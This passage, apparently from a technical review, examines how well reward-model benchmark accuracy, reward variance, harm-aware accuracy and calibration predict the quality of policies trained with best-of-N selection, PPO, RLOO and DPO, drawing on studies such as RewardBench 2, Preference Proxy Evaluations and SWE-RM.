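
| Agreement between accuracy and the drop ratio | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row matters most to a developer who just picks the most accurate reward model. It averages 1 divided by the final rank of the policy that came from that model, so a policy that always came second would score 0.5. Wen and colleagues think best-of-N is easier to predict because it changes the policy less and is more stable.

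Randomly swapping labels is a fairly simple kind of damage because it makes a reward model worse at everything. A real reward model may instead have a particular fault, such as a bias toward long answers. The researchers also trained reward models on different amounts of the data. The correlation with best-of-N results was much lower for these models than for models that differed in size. The researchers suspect this is because the models that differed in training data were very similar to one another.

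**Prompts.** Under best-of-N, accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with results on maths prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. A developer who plans to select answers to maths questions should therefore test on maths questions. Under PPO, maths accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with maths results, lower than the 0.31 for safety accuracy. One likely reason is that PPO updates a single policy on all the prompts together, so what it learns from one kind of prompt affects its answers to the others. Rewording the test prompts lowered the correlation only slightly under best-of-N, but under PPO the Spearman correlation fell steadily as the researchers reworded more of them.

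Drawing the test answers from the policy did not consistently help. The quality of the answers mattered more. For best-of-N, the most predictive pairs paired a middling answer with a poor one, and for PPO they paired a very good answer with a middling one. PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so a reward model used for PPO has to rank good answers correctly.

Wen and colleagues also recommend testing with more answers per prompt. Going from two answers to five raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains were smaller than the variation between random samples of two answers. The best of the other ranking measures reached 0.68 for best-of-N and 0.69 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. But raters have to compare those answers, and when the researchers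 fixed the number of comparisons instead, the extra answers helped for best-of-N and made no significant difference for PPO.

Expected calibration error, which measures how far a reward model's predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, had almost no predictive value. Its correlation with results was 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. The weak correlation makes sense for best-of-N, because doubling every score changes the calibration but not which responses are selected. Calibration may still matter to developers who read the scores as probabilities.

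Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a reward model's score were just the true score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. If A is the accuracy and d is the share of any gain in score that is a real gain in quality, their equations reduce to

$$d = \cos^2\big(\pi(1-A)\big).$$

If a reward model's errors were independent noise, a model with 90% accuracy would deliver 90% of the gain that its scores indicate, one with 80% accuracy would deliver 65%, and one with 75% accuracy would deliver half. In the experiments, some combinations differed widely from these predictions, and combinations with similar accuracy behaved differently as selection became stronger. The errors of real reward models are not independent noise, and accuracy counts errors without showing which answers they favour.

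How well test scores predict the trained model also depends on the training settings. In a separate set of PPO runs with the same reward models, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 with no KL penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. The main experiment, also run with no KL penalty, gave 0.61, so differences of about 0.1 between studies may mean little.

### Ranking the trained models by public vote

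A simulated ground truth leaves open whether real people would prefer the trained model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, put this to a public vote on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and choose the better one. The benchmark that came out of this work, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two datasets:

- The human preference set has 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 language models, in more than 121 languages.
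- The correctness set has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers from one language model, and an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong.

The researchers then chose nine popular reward models that ranked high on the first RewardBench. Each one scored 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and a random answer from the same 16 became the "rejected" one. The researchers trained nine copies of Llama on the resulting pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. DPO does not use a reward model to score new answers during training. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and three unaltered Llama models.

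| Reward model used for training | Arena score of the trained model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Spearman correlation with the public's ranking of 20 models, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.89 |
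| *No further training* | *1178* | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.86 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of the last four reward models is unreliable. None of the models trained with those four improved on the Llama model they started from. The gap between the best and worst trained models is 44 points, which means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

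Accuracy on the human preference set was the best single predictor of the Arena scores. The measure in the last column, which ranks the 20 language models by the reward model's choices and compares this ranking with the public's, had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models almost perfectly, yet it agreed with individual votes less often than any other reward model in the table. Errors on individual pairs cancel out when a ranking averages over hundreds of pairs, but training uses the individual pairs. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, their online summary of the work, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing language models.

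On the correctness set, mathematics was the most informative of the five subjects. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results on its weaker prompt categories usually predicted the Arena score better than its average did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

Overall, Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena scores. But they compared dozens of combinations of measure and category using the same nine trained models, so the best combination will look good partly by chance. Their benchmark also had an advantage over others, because its prompts and votes came from the same website as the final votes, as did most of the training prompts. This avoided most of the prompt mismatch that Wen and colleagues studied, so a developer with different users would probably see a weaker correlation.

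Among these nine reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores, so those that did better on RewardBench tended to produce models that people liked less. This is a serious warning to anyone choosing from the top of that leaderboard. But the researchers picked the nine for their high RewardBench scores, so the study can't show whether the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones.

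### Selection and training with RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested both uses with a much wider range of reward models. For best-of-N, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from Ai2, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. For each of 113 reward models, they then graded only the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. Across the reward models, average scores on RewardBench 2 and on these seven tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. The Factuality domain predicted the results best. The Math domain was especially predictive for mathematics and coding, while Focus and Ties, which test skills that none of the seven tests measure directly, were less predictive.

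The choice of Tulu 3 8B SFT contributed to this result. The researchers also tried stronger language models, but too many of the 16 answers those models gave were right, which left the reward models little to choose between. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies to a policy whose answers vary a lot in quality.

They trained the same language model using PPO with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores over nine tests. The language model scored 54.1 before training. A version that Ai2 had trained with DPO, on some of the same preference data, scored 60.3. Nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the language model to about that level, between 59.5 and 60.7. The three reward models corrupted with reversed labels did worse, and the worst of them lowered the language model's score to 38.0.

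The other five reward models had some of the highest benchmark scores, but their policies reached only 54.5 to 58.5. Each was mismatched with either the policy or the training prompts. Three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The other two were built on Tulu, but their preference data used different prompts from PPO.

Two reward models trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data show the effect of the base model especially clearly. The one built on Tulu scored 68.0 on RewardBench 2 and produced a policy that scored 60.4. The one built on Llama Instruct scored 72.6, but its policy reached only 54.5, barely above the starting point. The Llama-based model also did better in best-of-N selection, with 56.4 against 53.8. It therefore worked well for scoring fixed answers and did worse only when used for training. Lowering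 the KL penalty didn't help.

The mismatch does a lot of damage even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment doesn't show why, or what happens with more distantly related models. Malik and colleagues left out reward models that split text into tokens differently from the policy because such models are complicated to use in PPO. The researchers recommend applying a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model and prompts instead of downloading the model itself.

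Other benchmarks would have been no better at predicting these results. The five mismatched reward models also have the five highest scores on the first RewardBench. Policies trained with those five averaged 56.4, while policies trained with the nine good matched reward models averaged 60.1.

### Restricted range

The same experiment shows how much a correlation depends on which reward models are in the sample. The eight highest-scoring matched reward models had these results:

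| RewardBench 2 score | PPO result | Score minus mean | Result minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.5 | 59.8 | 6.54 | −0.24 | −1.55 |
| 68.0 | 60.4 | 6.04 | 0.36 | 2.19 |
| 64.9 | 59.9 | 2.94 | −0.14 | −0.40 |
| 60.0 | 59.5 | −1.96 | −0.54 | 1.05 |
| 60.0 | 60.1 | −1.96 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| 59.9 | 59.6 | −2.06 | −0.44 | 0.90 |
| 58.9 | 60.3 | −3.06 | 0.26 | −0.80 |
| 55.5 | 60.7 | −6.46 | 0.66 | −4.28 |

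The products add up to −3.02. Pearson correlation divides this sum by the square root of the two sums of squared deviations multiplied together:

$$r = \frac{-3.02}{\sqrt{150.9 \times 1.20}} \approx -0.22.$$

The reward model with the lowest test score produced the best policy. But with only eight data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6, so the sample provides very little evidence about whether higher scores help or harm the policy.

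Adding other reward models from the same experiment changes the picture completely:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with PPO results | Correlation with best-of-N results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight highest-scoring matched | 8 | −0.22 | 0.35 |
| All matched, including the three spoiled ones | 12 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| All except the three spoiled ones | 14 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| All | 17 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

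Including three reward models that no developer would use changes the correlation from −0.72 to +0.72. Even for best-of-N, where the test works well, the correlation drops from 0.91 to 0.35 when restricted to the eight good matched models.

Statisticians call this effect restricted range. Suppose each extra point on a test adds half a point to the trained model's result, and unrelated factors scatter the results with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is 0.93. If the sample includes only good reward models, and their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation falls to 0.45. An extra test point still predicts the same half-point gain, but the predicted differences between models are now small compared with the scatter.

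Restricted range can't fully explain the PPO results. A straight line fitted to all 12 matched reward models rises by about 0.3 points for each point on the test. At that rate, the PPO result should rise by almost 4 points between test scores of 55.5 and 68.5, but the eight results in that range all lie within 1.2 points of one another. The relationship flattens once the reward model is reasonably good. Something else, perhaps the small policy or the choice of final tests, probably limited the result beyond that point. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from several training runs for each reward model, which would hide any decline later in training.

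### Why the same evidence looks weak and strong

Wen and colleagues call correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 weak, while Malik and colleagues call 0.87 strong. The best-of-N figures are not far apart, and the teams describe them differently mostly because they wanted the test to do different things.

Malik and colleagues are right that accuracy is informative. Across 113 reward models of very different quality, those with low scores on RewardBench 2 were usually poor at best-of-N selection, and the lowest-scoring ones also ruined PPO training. A developer with fifty candidates can use such a test to discard most of them with very little compute. For best-of-N selection, a clear lead on relevant prompts is also a good reason to prefer one candidate over another.

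The sceptics are right that benchmark scores are a weaker guide once the developer has discarded the poor candidates. The remaining candidates are all good and have similar scores, which is when the correlation is lowest. For PPO, a reward model's match with the policy can then matter more than ten points on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues accept this, describing a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF training. A sensible way to spend the budget is to screen candidates with a cheap test, then run short training trials with the last few on the developer's own policy and prompts.

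### Replications from 2026

Later studies that compare similar reward models mostly find low correlations between accuracy and the trained policies' results. In *R-Align* (2026), which trained policies with generative reward models, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. On HelpSteer3, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and this narrow range alone could produce a low correlation. On the same benchmark, a score that also covers the quality of the reward models' reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with the policies' results. This fits the earlier finding that reward models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in the quality of their reasoning, and suggests that a finer measure can separate reward models that accuracy cannot. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports correlations below 0.4, and sometimes below zero, even for versions of accuracy that account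 for how much each mistake harms training.

Best-of-N results can also fail to predict training results. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compared several methods of training a reward model, using a larger reward model as the simulated ground truth. Three of the methods did about equally well in best-of-N selection, but the true score quickly fell for two of them during PPO training. A benchmark validated only on best-of-N would not have distinguished the three.

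For specialist tests, it is also hard to find a good measure of the final answers. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. It draws on 118 cases, each with six sessions, and gives the reward model a summary of the case so far. The chosen answer is the counsellor's reply in the original case. The rejected answer comes from a language model told to make a subtle mistake, such as not listening or making the client feel judged. Three licensed practitioners each reviewed 200 of the pairs, and the majority preferred the chosen answer in 96% of them.

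PRMB, the specialist test, ranked the reward models differently from RewardBench 2, the general one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads RewardBench 2, came 14th of 16 on PRMB. To find out which ranking was more useful, Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among 16 replies from each of four small language models. The Spearman correlation with the quality of the chosen replies was 0.70 for PRMB and 0.63 for RewardBench 2.

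That is a small advantage. The reported significance levels imply that the comparison covered only nine reward models, so two of them swapping ranks could account for the whole difference. The measure of quality is also a weak stand-in for good counselling. Zhou and colleagues compared each reply with the counsellor's own using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar the words of two texts are in meaning. They acknowledge that this is a surface-level measure and doesn't fully capture whether a reply is appropriate as therapy. A wise reply that takes a different approach from the counsellor's would score low. The benchmark also treats the counsellor's reply as the right answer, so a reward model that simply favours text resembling such replies would do well on both measures.

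Ma and colleagues used a measure closer to their goal when they validated *Personalized RewardBench*. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged whether each answer met the user's personal rubric. On the benchmark's own pairs, it favored the same answer as human raters 97.5% of the time. But the answers in those pairs differ sharply by design, and the judge gave the rejected ones much higher scores than people did, an average of 0.39 compared with 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. It may be less reliable when judging a small policy's answers, which are less clear-cut.

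The training results were also erratic. The policy, which had only half a billion parameters, averaged 0.14 before training. Best-of-N selection raised the average to between 0.18 and 0.23 with all six reward models. After PPO without a KL penalty, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.33, and two of the six policies scored lower than before training. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on questions about society. Yet this reward model's benchmark accuracy was higher on society questions than on lifestyle questions.

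Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that each reward model's accuracy has a margin of error of only about 3 points. That margin accounts for the choice of test questions, but not for the choice of six reward models or the random variation in a single PPO run. A developer would need repeated runs with different random seeds to know how much of the final ranking came from the reward models.

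## Measuring the score on the policy's own outputs

Most benchmark pairs contain answers by language models other than the one a developer plans to train. But during training, the reward model scores only on-policy outputs, meaning answers sampled from the policy itself. Two reward models with the same benchmark accuracy can therefore train very different policies. One may give the policy's answers clearly different scores while the other scores them all nearly the same. One may also make its mistakes on answers the policy often writes, while the other makes as many mistakes but on answers the policy almost never writes. A developer can check for both problems before training, using a few thousand answers sampled from the policy.

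### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure the spread of the scores with the reward variance. For a policy π, a prompt x and a reward model r, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's answers to the prompt, and y and y′ are two answers sampled independently. The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between two answers to the same prompt. An answer that the policy almost never writes adds almost nothing to it.

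Suppose scores can range from −1 to 1, and the policy is equally likely to write any of three answers. One reward model scores them 0.5, 0 and −0.5, a variance of about 0.167. Another scores them 0.02, 0 and −0.02, a variance of about 0.00027, which is 625 times smaller. Both put the answers in the same order, so they get the same result on any accuracy test that uses these answers. But RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other scores from each score, gives the best answer an advantage of 0.75 with the first reward model and 0.03 with the second.

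Razin and colleagues proved that low variance slows training, however accurate the reward model is. If T is the training time needed to raise the average quality of the answers to a prompt by a fixed amount, then

$$T \;\ge\; C\cdot\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

The average covers all the training prompts and uses the starting policy. The constant C depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the policy's architecture. The bound applies to both true quality and the reward model's score. In the example, the minimum time is 625^(1/3), or about 8.5, times longer with the second reward model, and the actual time may be longer still.

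The proof starts from an earlier result that low variance leads to a small gradient (the direction and size of the change that training makes to the policy's parameters). Razin and colleagues then show that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once the policy starts to move, and the policy leaves the flat region slowly.

Conversely, Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can train a policy quickly while ranking almost every pair of answers wrongly. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. The reward model only has to score one good answer far above all the others. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy could be as low as 0.2%.

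Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Training estimates the gradient from a small sample of answers, and when the true gradient is tiny, the estimate is mostly noise. Multiplying the scores amplifies the noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the results. They suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between the scores of different answers, but the best way to do this is an open question.

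### A perfectly accurate reward model that trained slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. They used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the simulated ground truth. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose answers were sampled from the policy. The remaining prompts kept their answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This kept the ranking of answers to each prompt, so the model was perfectly accurate, but it gave the policy almost nothing to learn from on those prompts.

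| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, unaltered | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The variances are comparable because the researchers put all the reward models' scores on one scale. They sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts, then subtracted each reward model's mean score over the 5,000 answers and divided by the standard deviation. This makes the total variance 1, so the figures in the table are roughly the share of each reward model's variance that lies between answers to the same prompt. The rest is variation in the average score from one prompt to another, which RLOO can't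 use because it compares only answers to the same prompt.

The flattened ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score more than training on ArmoRM directly. But this advantage did not last, and with the less accurate reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and in some cases could fall. Policies trained on accurate reward models also reached a given level of true quality with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy, meaning they changed less for the same gain.

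After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. The correlation was −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are based on only six reward models, and the negative ones are largely due to the flattened ArmoRM, which has perfect accuracy by design.

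Other versions of the experiment gave weaker results. With a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, the correlation between variance and the true gain was 0.41. It dropped to 0.26 when the researchers first fine-tuned that policy on answers from the reward models' training data. The five trained reward models then had variances between 0.69 and 0.76, too close together for the measure to separate them. Reward variance is therefore useful for identifying a reward model that barely distinguishes the policy's answers, but it is little help in choosing the best of several reward models with high variance.

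### On-policy and off-policy accuracy

In the table, as the share of on-policy training pairs falls from 100% to 0%, accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers rises from 63% to 76%, while accuracy on the policy's own answers drops from 66% to 59%. A developer who tested the five trained reward models only on UltraFeedback would have picked the one that was worst at ranking the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were poor for training policies and tended to cause overoptimization.

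Wen and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from on-policy test answers, probably because the wrong training labels in their experiment lowered accuracy on both on-policy and off-policy answers. The choice of test answers matters more when the reward models being compared were trained on different data, as published ones are.

Wide spread does not make up for poor accuracy. Razin and colleagues also trained policies with four published reward models, and got these results for Pythia-2.8B, this time after fine-tuning it on UltraFeedback:

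| Reward model | RewardBench score | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Gain in its own score | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.518 | 73.5% | 0.288 | 0.167 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.419 | 72.0% | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.527 | 74.1% | 0.384 | 0.131 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.540 | 64.3% | 0.583 | 0.094 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the widest spread and the lowest accuracy. Training against it raised its own score twice as much as training against GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised that model's score, but raised true quality by little more than half as much. A developer who looked only at the training curves would have thought RM-Gemma-2B was the best of the four.

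The best reward model also changed with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B came third here but first for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, with a true gain of 0.320 against 0.280 for the runner-up. For Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best. Variance also depends on the policy. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had a variance of 0.500 on the fine-tuned Llama but 0.261 on the instruction-tuned one. A similar effect may partly explain the poor results in RewardBench 2's PPO experiments when the reward model and the policy had different base models.

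### Errors that help and errors that harm

Reward variance leaves out which answers receive the wrong scores. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts errors by what they do to training, and finds that some of them speed it up. The theory covers a simple policy with a single prompt and a short list of possible answers. If the answers share no features, training changes the log-odds parameter (the logit) of an answer y at the rate

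$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

which is the answer's current probability times its advantage over the average score. A common answer with a modest advantage can therefore grow faster than a rare answer with a large one.

In one of the paper's simulations, the best answer scores 1, a mediocre answer scores 0.8, and three bad answers score −1. The policy starts with a probability of 5% for the best answer, 50% for the mediocre one, and 15% for each bad one. The average score is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45, or 0. The logit of the best answer then grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and that of the mediocre answer at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. The best answer's probability falls at first, despite its higher score. The policy ends up writing the mediocre answer almost every time, and it stays there for a long while because its scores now hardly vary, which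 leaves it little to learn from.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.9, so the mediocre answer has an advantage of −0.1 and starts losing probability. The best answer has an advantage of 1.9, its logit grows at a rate of 0.095, and the policy moves straight towards it. The researchers proved that the time saved by this error grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability approaches zero. But if the two answers have much in common, learning one also helps the policy learn the other, so it need not get stuck on the mediocre answer.

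The full set of categories is as follows:

| Kind of error | When it occurs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores higher than the best one | The policy can learn to write the bad answer |
| Harmful | A bad answer gets a middling score, and the policy writes it more often than the best one | The policy can stall on the bad answer |
| Benign | An answer's wrong score is below the policy's starting average | The answer usually gains no probability, so little changes unless it was the best one |
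| Benign | The policy almost never writes the answer | The error has almost no influence |
| Beneficial | A mediocre answer gets a low score, and the policy writes it more often than the best one | The policy can reach the best answer sooner |

The trap also appears in real language models. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on requests that each carried two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the policy at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one. In that setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught both constraints in about half of the runs. In the others the policy learned neither, presumably because it rarely wrote a fully correct answer to learn from. With some other pairs of constraints, partial credit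 worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A developer therefore needs to know how often the starting policy writes fully correct answers before choosing between the two rewards.

### Harm-aware accuracy

The same paper turns the first kind of benign error into a test. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, harm-aware accuracy counts the pair as correct if

$$r(x,y^-) < \max\big\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\,\big\},$$

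where r̄(x) is the average score of a sample of the policy's own answers. With several rejected answers, the highest-scoring one must satisfy the condition.

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer to the tenant's question at 1.2 and the rejected one at 1.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this pair as an error. If ten answers sampled from the policy average 1.8, harm-aware accuracy counts the pair as correct, because the rejected answer scores below that average and training will still push the policy away from it. The average normally rises during training, so an answer that starts below it should stay below it. If the sampled answers average 1.0, the rejected answer has a positive advantage and the pair counts as an error on both measures.

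This leniency can hide harmful errors. In the first case, the chosen answer, "three months", also scores below the average, so training pushes the policy away from it too. That is harmless only if the policy can write another answer that is at least as good. Harm-aware accuracy will also count fewer of a reward model's mistakes if the model overrates everything the policy writes, because that raises the average.

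The researchers tested the measure with 13 reward models and four small policies. They trained each policy with each reward model three times, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, and again took ArmoRM as the truth. Accuracy came from pairs on the training prompts. The published results imply these Spearman correlations between each measure and the gain in true quality:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
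|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two instruction-tuned Llama models and made almost no difference for the others. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures were nearly identical for every reward model, probably because this policy had no instruction training and its own answers scored too low for any mistakes to count as harmless. Even the best correlation is weak, and with 13 reward models a true correlation of 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero. Giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to write did not consistently help.

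The reward model InternLM2-1.8B shows that all these figures can fail to predict how training will change the true score. It ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly, close to the middle of the group. It was the best of the 13 reward models for OLMo-2-1B-SFT, raising the true score by 0.281. But with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct it lowered the true score by 1.945, while the other 12 all raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. Its harm-aware accuracy was about 85% with both policies. Its low score on RewardBench 2 (39.0) might have been a warning, but RM-Gemma-2B scored only 30.6 and worked well with the same Llama model.

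The choice of prompts also matters. When the researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, both versions of accuracy predicted the results much less well, and the correlations were negative. The researchers suggest that rankings carry too little information about true quality for any version of accuracy to predict training results reliably.

### Calibration

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, extended calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, from pairs to longer rankings. They applied it to reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For an item with four answers, the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry to more than two answers, gives answer i a probability of being the best equal to

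$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}.$$

Scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 become probabilities of about 55%, 20%, 12% and 12%.

To calculate the expected calibration error, a tester sorts the probabilities into bins, ten of equal width in this study. For each bin, the tester finds the gap between the average probability and the share of answers that were right, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose 250 prompts yield 1,000 probabilities that all fall into two bins. In one, 750 answers have an average probability of 10%, but 110 of them (14.7%) are right. In the other, 250 answers have an average probability of 70%, but 140 (56%) are right. The error is 0.75 × 0.047 + 0.25 × 0.14, or 0.07. This reward model is overconfident because its high probabilities are too high and its low ones are too low.

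Thies and colleagues found that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate. This relationship was strongest for the Focus and Safety domains and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. They suggest that in mathematics a small error makes the whole answer wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

They left the effect on training to future work. Calibration alone is probably a poor guide to that effect, as it was for Wen and colleagues. If half of a policy's answers are right, a reward model that gives every answer a 50% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores have zero variance, so the policy learns nothing from them. Coding agents provide evidence that calibration might matter, because their developers sometimes use the predicted probability as the reward.

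### Two scorers that select equally well

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for agents that fix problems in real software. The reward model reads the full record of an agent's attempt and judges whether the attempt solved the problem, answering "yes" or "no". The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The training labels came from running software tests on each attempt.

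Two early versions, scorers A and B, did about equally well at selection. Keeping the highest-scoring of 32 attempts at each problem raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 points with A and 4.5 points with B. But when used as rewards in reinforcement learning, A's scores improved the agent smoothly, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

Selection depends only on which attempt comes first, whereas training uses all the scores. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at one problem and the first two succeed:

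| Attempt | Score from A | Score from B | RLOO advantage with A | RLOO advantage with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.53 | +0.43 |
| Success | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.40 | −0.37 |
| Failure | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.53 | −0.10 |

Both scorers select a successful attempt, but training with B would make the other success less likely and one of the failures slightly more likely.

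Shum and colleagues detected the difference with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Because the AUC pools attempts at different problems, a scorer can also raise its AUC by recognizing easy problems, which doesn't help the agent choose between attempts at the same problem. Pairwise accuracy within each problem would be a more direct check.

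Other results in the paper confirm that selection can hide large differences. When the researchers changed the ratio of successes to failures in the training data from 2:1 to 1:8, the calibration error for one agent's attempts rose from 0.121 to 0.541, but the share of problems solved by selection fell only from 71.0% to 70.6%.

For the final training runs, Shum and colleagues compared four rewards. One combined the test results with the finished reward model, SWE-RM, by adding its score (between 0 and 1) to 1 for a solved problem, 0 for an unsolved one and −0.5 for an unfinished attempt. A solved problem therefore never earned less than an unsolved one, and the reward model mainly separated attempts with the same test result. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, this combination solved 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for the tests alone. The results on four other benchmarks,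 in percent, were:

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
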